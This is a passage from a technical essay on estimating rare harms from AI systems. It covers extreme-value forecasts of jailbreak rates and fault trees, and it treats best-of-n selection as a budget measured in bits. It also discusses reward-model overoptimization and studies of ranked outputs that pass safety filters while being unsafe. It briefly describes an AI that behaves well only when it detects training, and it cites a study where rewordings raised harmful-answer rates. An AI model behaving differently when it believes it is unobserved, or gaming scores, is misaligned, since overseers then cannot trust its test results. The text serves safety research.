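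One method measures how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, then tracks how the highest probability grows as more requests are tested. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the negative logarithm of this highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of requests rises tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or 5 in 100,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have a probability of e⁻²·⁵, or 8 percent. A system that looks safe in a test of 1,000 requests could therefore fail quickly in wide use.

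Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability in sets of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled requests, were too low 72 percent of the time.

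The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or 5.6 bits. Most forecasts were much closer than that, so the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or nearly 12 bits. The operator's need is closer to a forecast of the chance of at least one harmful answer. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test requests, those forecasts still had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 4.3 bits.

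For most of these forecasts, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. Importance sampling can estimate this broader probability with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the method predicted them well. In both studies, however, the test requests and the later ones came from the same source.

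### Adding up the parts of an accident

Engineers have long estimated the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into events that have occurred before. A fault tree is a diagram of how these events can combine to cause the accident. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of independent events that must occur together, and adds the probabilities of events that can each cause the accident alone.

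Suppose a blackout on a neighbouring grid requires a badly timed program, low reserves on that grid and a faulty safety switch. If these events are independent and have probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, the blackout has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A few tens of thousands of observations would be enough to estimate each of the three probabilities.

But the events may share a cause. If all three happen only during cold spells, which make up 1 percent of the year, their probabilities within a cold spell must be 10 percent, 10 percent and 1 percent to give the same yearly figures. The chance of a blackout is then 10⁻⁴ during a cold spell and 10⁻⁶ overall, which is 10,000 times the first estimate. The operator would have overstated the budget by 13.3 bits, even though each individual probability was correct.

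*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar method for AI agents. Testers split a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and see whether it reaches the next. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The chance of passing all four in one run is then at most about 6 in 100,000, with 97.5 percent confidence. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would show only that the chance of success is below about 9 percent.

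The number of attempts the agent can be allowed depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record implies that its chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that dependence between milestones can invalidate the calculation. If a hidden condition determines whether the agent succeeds at everything or at nothing, its chance of passing two milestones is the same as its chance of passing one, and multiplying the two chances gives a figure that is far too low.

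Fault trees have a more basic weakness for setting a budget. They include only accidents that engineers can foresee, and the specification can often rule those out. The paths to catastrophe that matter most for p are missing from both the tree and the specification.

Experts can estimate the risk from what the tree leaves out, but they have to be extremely sure of their estimates. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that p is 10⁻¹⁰ and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is 10⁻⁶. If p is 10⁻⁶, a million independent decisions would have a 63 percent chance of causing harm, even without selection. The overall chance of harm is then about 6 percent, six times the tolerance. The system could be allowed only if the experts were more than 98 percent sure of the lower figure.

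### Lessons from aircraft software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same difficulty in aviation. If a system may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined predicting reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six stages. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. Another proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by vote. The calculated reliability then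 depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that it was often impossible to demonstrate that the most critical software met its requirements, even where engineers might be able to meet them. The paper grew out of discussions about requirements for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a later international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

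Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act slowly but engineers can test quickly. Testing a system that receives one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The grid operator may be in this position. At a tenth of a second per simulated program, 30 billion trials would take 95 years on one computer, but about five weeks on a thousand.

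But the simulator has to be able to produce the harm. If the engineers build it from the verifier's world model, it will treat the neighbouring grid as a fixed supply, and no number of trials will cause a blackout there. Fast simulation helps only if the simulator is more complete than that model. Even then, the 30 billion trials rule out only the harms that the simulator can represent.

### Problems that more trials don't solve

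The rule of three assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share equipment, operators or a period of continuous running. In the grid example, 30 billion simulations might all use weather records from the same 365 days. For a harm that depends on the weather, the operator has at most 365 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of dangerous days is then 0.8 percent, however many programs the operator tries on each day.

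Changes in what people ask of a system can reduce the budget just as much. Suppose one request in a thousand has a harm rate of 10⁻⁷ and the others carry no risk, so that p is 10⁻¹⁰. If these risky requests grow to a tenth of the total, p rises to 10⁻⁸, which uses up the whole budget of 6.64 bits. Small changes in wording can have an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the model's safeguards. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 10 million to 28 percent.

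Some harms can't appear in a test because they take time to develop or depend on how other people react. An electrical transformer that fails after two years of slightly excessive heat will survive a six-month trial. Wu and Hilton discuss an AI that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing it on a range of inputs wide enough to include anything it might encounter in use, and estimating the probability that it does something catastrophic on any of them. This would require a formal definition of a catastrophe and methods that work at extremely low probabilities.

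An operator can reduce some of these problems by testing on many years of weather, giving extra weight to risky requests and using several kinds of judge. The operator cannot correct for harms that no judge would recognize, because the data contain no trace of them. Any value of p the operator uses therefore covers only the harms that the tests could have revealed.

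## How much selection does a task need?

The formula D/(Tp) gives the most selection the operator may use. The least selection the task needs depends on the base success rate, s, and the success rate the task requires, t. Calculating this minimum assumes a reliable test of success, such as a proof checker or a replay of past grid data that shows what a program would have saved. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that with a flawed score, success rises more slowly or even falls as selection increases.

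### The minimum

A ratio cap r limits the chance of success to r · s, just as it limits the chance of harm to r · p. To raise the success rate to t, the operator therefore needs a cap of at least t/s, or log₂(t/s) bits.

Suppose one accepted program in 100 saves enough money, and the operator wants a 95 percent chance of getting one. Then t/s is 95, and the minimum is log₂ 95, or 6.57 bits. The binary formula used earlier for harm gives a minimum KL divergence of kl(0.95, 0.01), or 6.03 bits.

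A simple selector achieves both minimums. About 95 percent of the time, it draws programs until one succeeds and returns that one. Otherwise it draws one program and returns it whether or not it succeeds. Compared with always returning the first draw, this makes every successful program 95 times as likely to be returned and every failing program about a twentieth as likely.

The base success rate, s, usually matters much more than the target. Each tenfold drop in s adds 3.32 bits. Raising the target from 50 to 95 percent adds only 0.93 bits, and raising it from 95 to 100 percent adds 0.07.

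### Stopping at the first success

The operator can draw programs one at a time and use the first that succeeds. Beirami and colleagues analyze this rule under the name "rewind-and-repeat". The rule divides the probability of every successful program by s and never returns a failing one. The ratio cap is therefore 1/s, which is 100 in the example, or 6.64 bits. The KL divergence is also 6.64 bits, because every program the rule returns has the same ratio. The rule takes 1/s draws on average, which is 100 draws in the example.

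An unlucky run could take much longer, so the operator may want to set a limit. The chance that n draws all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.01, this first falls below 5 percent at 299 draws, which give just over a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

Best-of-299 has the same chance of success if every successful program outscores every failing one. But it always makes all 299 draws and returns the highest-scoring program, which can make the best programs up to 299 times as likely. If a limited search finds no success, the operator uses the last program drawn. The table compares the rules.

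| Rule | Chance of success | Average draws | Ratio cap in bits | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success, at most 299 draws | 95% | 95 | 6.57 | 6.03 |
| First success, no limit | 100% | 100 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Best-of-299 | 95% | 299 | up to 8.22 | up to 6.79 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 99.996% | 1,000 | up to 9.97 | up to 8.52 |

The extra 1.65 bits for best-of-299 go toward ranking the successful programs against each other. If the task only requires a program that saves enough, this ranking adds risk without benefiting the operator.

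Of the ten programs from the first section, programs 8, 9 and 10 save at least 80, so s is 0.07, and 42 draws give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Stopping at the first success returns the harmful program 10 in 13.6 percent of cases, while best-of-42 returns it in 34.4 percent. Best-of-42 raises the average saving from about £83,100 to £88,500 a day, but it makes harm two and a half times as likely.

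A limit of n draws also protects an operator who doesn't know s. The ratio cap can't exceed n, so a search that stops after 64 draws uses at most 6 bits, however hard the request is.

The operator can also estimate the selection afterwards from the number of draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence in nats. A success on draw 50 gives 4.48 nats, or 6.46 bits, and a success on the first draw gives zero. Single estimates are rough, so the operator should average them over many searches that have no limit on the number of draws. If requests differ in difficulty, the hardest ones will have used more selection than this average.

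### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

The KL figures for best-of-n in the table use the bound ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. To derive it, rank all outputs by score, and let u be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. The probability density of the winner is therefore n · uⁿ⁻¹, and since the base density is 1, this is also the ratio of selected to base probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winners:

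KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats,

because ln u averages −1/n among winners. For large n, this is about 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, less than the ratio cap.

The derivation treats scores as continuous, but one output may cover a range of u, and its ratio is then the average over that range. Averaging evens out the ratios and lowers the KL divergence, so the formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed.

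They also showed that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For best-of-299 and a δ of one in ten million, that is under 0.02 nats. The error grows without limit once n is large enough to draw the best output many times. In tests with a small Google model, the formula was clearly too high at around 20 draws for questions with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" The formula is also too high when the score is pass-or-fail, because best-of-n can't rank the successes. In the example, the KL divergence of best-of-1,000 then stays below 6.64 bits, although the formula gives 8.52.

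Beirami and colleagues prefer best-of-n to stopping at a threshold because it gives a better trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, the chance that the selected output beats one ordinary draw. For a win rate of 99.5 percent, best-of-199 has a KL divergence of about 6.20 bits, compared with 6.64 for stopping at the first output in the top 1 percent. But best-of-199 has a ratio cap of 7.64 bits, one bit higher than the threshold's, so the threshold is the better choice for an operator whose budget is a ratio cap.

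The same is true of Best-of-Poisson, which makes a random number of draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method. For evenly distributed scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average score, but its ratio cap equals its average number of draws, which is about the same as the cap for best-of-n.

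### Building a performance curve from one pool

Operators rarely know s in advance, and it differs between requests. They can measure how success grows with selection without running a separate experiment for every n:

1. Collect a representative set of tasks and draw N outputs for each from the base distribution.
2. Record each output's score and whether it succeeds.
3. For each n up to N, calculate how often a random subset of n outputs from the pool would lead to a success.
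4. Average over the tasks and plot the result against log₂ n for a ratio cap, or against the KL bound.
5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times on tasks and outputs resampled with replacement. The middle 95 percent of the resulting curves gives a confidence interval.

Step 3 has an exact formula. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. If m of the N outputs succeed, the chance that a subset of n contains at least one success is

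1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n).

This estimate, known as pass@n, is correct on average over possible pools. For best-of-n with a finer score, the output ranked i-th in the pool is selected with probability C(N − i, n − 1)/C(N, n). The success rate is the sum of these probabilities over the successful outputs.

A curve from a small pool can look more precise than it is. Suppose a pool of 1,000 programs for one task contains ten successes. The formula gives a 97 percent chance of success in 299 draws. But at 95 percent confidence, ten successes are compatible with any s from 0.48 to 1.83 percent. The true chance could be anywhere from 76 to 99.6 percent, and the selection needed for 95 percent success could be anywhere from 5.7 to 7.6 bits. A pool of 10,000 with 100 successes would narrow the range for the selection needed to about 0.6 bits.

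The operator also can't calculate how much selection a task needs from the average success rate alone. Suppose half of all requests have an s of 50 percent and the other half have an s of 0.1 percent. To reach 95 percent success overall, 90 percent of the hard requests must succeed even if every easy one does, which takes a ratio cap of 900, or 9.8 bits. Applying the formula log₂(t/s) to the average success rate, about 25 percent, gives only 1.9 bits. The formula still gives a valid minimum for averages, but that minimum can be far too low.

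The formula for pass@n also works only up to n = N. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, examine how to estimate pass@n for larger n. The usual method fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes and extends it. They object that the points on the curve aren't independent, because they all come from the same samples, and that some are much more precise than others. The curve may also not be straight, or may become straight only when n is larger than N.

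Their alternative estimates how difficulty varies across tasks. It assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits that distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each task. It also draws more from the hardest tasks, because success at large n depends almost entirely on them. An easy task is almost certain to be solved within 100 draws whether its s is 25 or 75 percent. With 10,000 draws in total, this method predicted the results of 10,000 draws per task much better than earlier methods did.

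The forecast still depends on the assumed distribution. A beta distribution gives no task a success rate of exactly zero, so it implies that enough draws would solve every task. If the base model can't do some tasks at all, the forecast will be too optimistic at very large n. An operator who needs a firm figure should draw a pool at least as large as the planned n.

### What repeated sampling has achieved

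Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, argued for repeated sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open model fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt system fixed 43 percent.

More recent studies cover programs with machine-checked proofs. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) presents a small model that breaks a statement about a program into simpler ones and proves each. On Verina, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks, its success rate rose from 29.1 percent with one run to 68.8 percent with 32. *AlgoVeri* (2026) asks models to write both a classical algorithm and its proof. The table gives the least selection that could explain each improvement, log₂(t/s), and the most that n attempts allow, log₂ n.

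| Study and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Minimum bits | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Brown and colleagues, contest programs by a very small model | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Verina | 29.1% | 68.8% (32) | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| *AlgoVeri*, algorithms in the language Dafny by an open model | 6.1% | 18.2% (10) | 1.6 | 3.3 |

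The gap between the last two columns is wide because tasks differ in difficulty. Most of the later attempts go to problems the model rarely solves, and the ratio for those problems can be close to n.

Several of these success rates depend on imperfect tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. Making 250 attempts gives wrong solutions many chances to pass such a test by luck. Tests can also reject solutions known to be correct, as they did for 35 of 122 contest problems.

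A formal proof rules out passing by luck, but the specification may not describe the whole task. The table's *AlgoVeri* figures count only programs that the verifier accepted and a language model then judged to match the request. The verifier alone accepted 9.1 percent of the open model's programs with one attempt and 33.8 percent with ten, so the share of accepted programs that also matched the request fell from about two-thirds to just over half. Some models assumed a contradiction, from which anything follows, or wrote a simpler algorithm than requested. An operator who took 9.1 percent as s would set the minimum for 95 percent success at 3.4 bits, when the real task needs at least 4.

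### Attempts that contain a search

By late 2026, the strongest systems solve most of these benchmarks in one attempt. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, gave an unmodified Anthropic model a set of tools for Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In a single run, their system proved or refuted all 189 Verina statements and 597 of 600 statements from industrial software. On the industrial set, earlier specialized provers had managed at most 3 percent with eight attempts. The system did less well on harder material, proving 52.7 percent of 2,000 new statements about programs translated from Rust, with half an hour for each statement.

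"One attempt" can involve a lot of work here, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 subsidiary agents in one run. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *h1* that attempt counts are no longer comparable between systems. One earlier system allows 16 revisions of the proof plan per attempt, and another allows 50 rounds of work. Their own system keeps a model working on a proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out, and one successful attempt took 1,123 rounds of reflection.

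One long attempt can also be more efficient than several shorter ones. On five open mathematical problems, single attempts by *h1* succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of $138, while groups of three shorter attempts cost $202 to match that rate. The advantage depends on how well the model uses feedback. In *AlgoVeri*, an older open model did no better by repairing its work than by starting afresh with the same amount of computing.

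This complicates the count of bits. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, but that cap assumes every draw comes from the base distribution. When a model revises a program 15 times in response to error messages, the final program may be far more than 15 times as likely as it would be in a first draft. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their forecasts for the same reason. The operator can avoid the problem by treating the result of a complete run as one draw from the base. A single run then uses no bits, the best of ten runs uses up to 3.32, and both s and p have to come from complete runs.

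Searching for a proof is less of a concern than searching for a program, because choosing among proofs of a fixed program doesn't change what the program does. The search affects harm only through which programs get a proof. Suppose half of all programs meet the specification, but a weak prover can prove this for only one program in 100. Keeping only the proved programs then uses up to 6.64 bits of selection, and a prover that succeeds whenever a proof exists would reduce this to 1 bit. But if a model writes the program and the proof together, more search also favours programs that are easy to prove.

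### Why a stronger base model needs fewer bits

A better model has a higher s. If s rises from 1 to 20 percent, the minimum for 95 percent success falls from 6.57 to 2.25 bits. Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family had success curves of a similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. A stronger model therefore needs fewer draws by a roughly constant factor, which saves a roughly constant number of bits. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reported a model that solved 93.0 percent of a standard set of mathematics problems with 2,048 samples each. An earlier prover of the same size had solved 92.2 percent with 8,192. Using a quarter as many samples lowers the ratio cap by 2 bits.

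In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain more exactly what makes a model a good base. They compare it with a reference policy that does the task well. The model's coverage at N is the share of the reference policy's answers that are at least N times less likely under the model. They prove that best-of-n with about N draws falls short by roughly this share. If a good answer is 1,000 times less likely under the model than under the reference policy, it will seldom turn up in 100 draws.

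Training lowers the KL divergence of the good answers from the model. This divergence is an average, so it can fall even when coverage, which depends on the extremes, gets worse. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success for large N. An operator should therefore measure s for each new model rather than infer it from a lower training loss.

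Selection can be a cheap substitute for a better model, but it uses some of the optimization budget. In a comparison by Brown and colleagues, five attempts by an inexpensive model fixed more software faults than one attempt by either of two stronger models, at less than a third of the cost. Selecting from those five attempts uses up to 2.32 bits, while a single attempt by a stronger model uses none.

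A new base model, like a fine-tuned one, needs a new estimate of p. Suppose a developer trains a new model to imitate only the successful outputs of the old one. If the imitation is perfect, s rises from 1 to 100 percent and the operator no longer needs to select. But the training also makes every successful output 100 times as likely, including any harmful ones. If all the harmful outputs were successes, p is now 100 times as high, the same as if the operator had kept the old model and stopped at the first success. A model that became better at the task in some other way could have a lower p, or a higher one if it has learned that drawing on the neighbouring grid saves money.

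## When does more selection make results worse?

An operator who can test reliably for success can stop at the first program that passes. Usually, though, the operator only has a score that estimates how good each program is. The program with the highest score may be excellent, or its score may be too high, and in a long search most of the top-scoring programs can be overrated.

### Why the top candidate is overrated

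Suppose a simulator forecasts how much each control program will save per day, in thousands of pounds. Of the programs the AI writes, 45 percent save 50 and another 45 percent save 60, and the simulator forecasts both exactly. The remaining 10 percent are fragile programs that save 40. The simulator forecasts 80 for half of these and 0 for the other half, so its forecasts for fragile programs are right on average.

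| Draws n | Average forecast for the chosen program | Average true saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| 10 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| 100 | 79.9 | 40.1 |

With up to three draws, selection mostly helps the operator find programs that save 60 instead of 50. Beyond that, more draws mostly lead the operator to pick from the 5 percent of programs that are fragile and have a forecast of 80. With 100 draws, the operator expects to save almost 80 but saves 40, which is worse than using the first program drawn.

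Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Overrating doesn't always make the choice worse. If the simulator's errors followed the same bell curve for every program, the savings would fall short of the simulator's estimate, but the operator would still get better programs by drawing more. The choice gets worse in the example because the fragile programs have both the lowest savings and the largest errors.

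### How many times can the curve turn?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this effect in language models. They used one reward model, a system that scores answers, as a stand-in for the true reward, and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimized harder against the imitations and the KL divergence grew, the true reward first rose and then fell.

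Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof relies on best-of-n steadily shifting probability towards outputs with higher scores.

As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The average reward under best-of-n is then 0.61 at n = 3, about 0.05 at n = 45 and over 0.99 at n = 5,000, so the curve changes direction twice.

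*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-of-n curve, which plots average true reward against n, can't have more turning points than the plot of average true reward against score percentile. If true reward rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak, and an operator can stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps.

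### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the turning point using a set of outputs with both a score and a known true reward. It first converts each score to its rank u between 0 and 1, as in the derivation of the best-of-n formula. If R(u) is the average true reward at u, the average under best-of-n is the integral of R(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹. The curve is flat where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

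∫ R(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The term 1 + n · ln u is positive for outputs that become more likely when n increases slightly, and negative for those that become less likely. At n = 10, the boundary is near the 90th percentile. At the turning point, the gains from outputs above the boundary balance the losses from those below it. HedgeTune solves the equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. An operator still has to check that the result is a peak, because the equation also holds at a minimum.

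The method can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random but favours high scores. In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one request and made higher scores mean lower true reward only within the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

They also tested reward models they had trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward rose and then fell with more selection, tuning found settings close to the peak. The best setting was no selection when worse answers always scored higher.

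These gains depend on knowing the true reward for the calibration outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting it from a stronger reward model or an AI judge that is too expensive for routine use. That can work for helpfulness or correctness, but if the judge misses the same harms as the score, HedgeTune will set n too high.

### Selection after an imperfect safety check

The study closest to the operator's situation is Wachi and colleagues' work on best-of-n after a learned safety filter. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned output passes the filter but is unsafe, which is a kind of uncaught harm.

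They first simulated a simple problem with three classes of output. The score equals the true reward plus a random error that follows a bell curve, and the last column gives the error's standard deviation.

| Class | Share of draws | True reward | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and accepted | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe but accepted | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Unsafe outputs make up 2.5 percent of those the filter accepts. On average they score much lower than the safe ones, but their scores vary five times as much, so a few score extremely high.

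The simulation drew N outputs, including those the filter later rejected. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of returned outputs rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the mean true reward fell from about 0.786 to 0.200. When Wachi and colleagues chose at random among the accepted outputs instead of ranking them by score, the unsafe share stayed near its base rate however many outputs they drew. The harm therefore came from the ranking, not from generating more outputs.

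They confirmed this by changing one feature of the problem at a time:

- With the same small errors for safe and unsafe outputs, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32, so selection made the system safer.
- With an error spread of 0.6 for unsafe outputs, the unsafe share at N = 8,192 was 70 percent.
- With no unsafe outputs among those accepted, the unsafe share was zero at every N.

### How close does the harm come to the np bound?

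In Wachi and colleagues' two-output example, the harmful output always had the higher score, so the chance of selecting it was 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the exact form of the np bound. The table compares the bound with their less extreme three-class problem, using 1 percent as the chance that a draw is both unsafe and accepted. The shares for 100 and 1,000 draws are calculated here from the problem's settings, and the last share is the simulated result.

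| Draws N | Highest possible unsafe share | Actual unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | about 14% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 69% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 99.96% |

At N = 100, the operator has about 39 safe candidates, and only about 15 percent of unsafe outputs would outscore the best of them. The bound therefore overstates the risk by more than a factor of four. As the search continues, more unsafe outputs appear and the best safe score rises only slowly, so the actual share approaches the bound.

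Wachi and colleagues give a general condition under which the selected output becomes almost certain to be unsafe as the number of draws, N, increases. This happens if there is a score threshold that rises with N such that the expected number of unsafe draws above it grows without limit, while the expected number of safe draws above it shrinks to zero.

### A remedy that caps probability ratios

Wachi and colleagues propose "constrained pessimistic sampling" as a remedy. It works in four steps:

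1. Discard the outputs that the filter rejects.
2. Limit the remaining scores to a fixed range, so that no output can have an extreme score.
3. Give each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The user sets β, and the method chooses λ so that the weights average 1.
4. Draw one output at random in proportion to the weights.

As β decreases, the weights go from nearly equal to favouring the highest scores. The paper's proof shows that no weight can exceed 1 + M/β, where M is the width of the score range. The method therefore satisfies a ratio cap of 1 + M/β relative to the accepted outputs for any number of draws.

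In the three-class problem, M is 4 and the base harm rate among accepted outputs is 2.5 percent. The next table compares the limit from the ratio cap with the unsafe share Wachi and colleagues measured at N = 8,192.

| β | Ratio cap | Limit on unsafe share | Measured unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 100% | 4.2% |
| 0.02 | 201 | 100% | 15.2% |

With β = 1, the mean true reward also stayed near 0.79, so the remedy did not reduce performance in this problem. It brought the unsafe share slightly below the base rate, because most unsafe outputs have low scores.

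The paper's own guarantee uses a different measure, C, which is the probability ratio averaged over the selected outputs. If κ is the base harm rate among accepted outputs, the harm rate after selection is at most

κ + √( (C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ) ).

For rare harms, this limit is far weaker than the ratio cap. With κ = 10⁻¹⁰ and C = 5, it allows a harm rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 20 harms in a million decisions, while a ratio cap of 5 limits the harm rate to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An operator who adopts the remedy should therefore calculate the budget from the largest weight.

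Neither guarantee makes the filter any better. With β set very high, the system still returns unsafe outputs at the base rate.

### The same test with language models

Wachi and colleagues then gave 714 harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter language model and drew 256 responses to each. One model filtered the responses for safety, another scored them, and a separate classifier decided which were really unsafe.

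With the reward model Beaver, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1 percent at N = 1 to 13.4 percent at N = 256, while with another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8 percent. The candidate responses, filter and safety labels were identical, so the difference came entirely from how the two models ranked the responses.

An unsafe response is returned either when the filter accepts no safe response to that request or when an unsafe response outscores all the safe ones. Drawing more responses made the first case rarer, and by N = 256 it accounted for 1.6 percent of returned responses under both reward models. The second case accounted for 11.7 percent with Beaver and 5.3 percent with Skywork. A different safety filter gave a similar but smaller effect with Beaver, with the unsafe share rising from 12.1 to 14.8 percent.

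The remedy kept the unsafe share closer to the base rate when responses were scored with Beaver. With Skywork, though, it returned unsafe responses 8.7 percent of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8 percent for ordinary best-of-n. If the score ranks safe responses highest, limiting selection also limits the reduction in unsafe responses.

The np bound is uninformative here because, with a base rate of 9.1 percent, it passes 100 percent at 11 draws. With Beaver, the unsafe rate rose by a factor of less than 1.5. This is good evidence that selecting by ordinary scores can be much less harmful than the worst case. But unsafe responses were common enough here to count, and another fallible model classified which ones were "really unsafe."

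### Which errors reach the top?

Yano and colleagues studied the same kind of competition between correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and programming problems. A second draw helps if a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one, but whether the thousandth helps depends on which group has more of the extremely high scores.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the wider spread. The turning point is roughly

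n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in spreads)²) ).

n* is very sensitive to the difference in spreads. When the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 if the spreads differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A small error in measuring the spreads could therefore lead an operator to search hundreds of times longer than they should.

Several leading reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so the conditions for results to improve and then worsen with more selection are common in practice.

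Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two bell curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. The system stops drawing once it passes the estimated n*, but never before 32 draws. This rule beat ordinary best-of-n with far fewer draws where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, but brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising.

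Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each request, and found fewer failures. The four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task. All six were in programming, which is also the operator's task. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

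The shorter search may explain part of the difference, because 32 draws rarely reach the most extreme scores. Gui and colleagues show in theory how the outcome depends on the errors, for cases where the errors are unrelated to the true reward:

- If the errors follow a bell curve, results keep improving as n grows.
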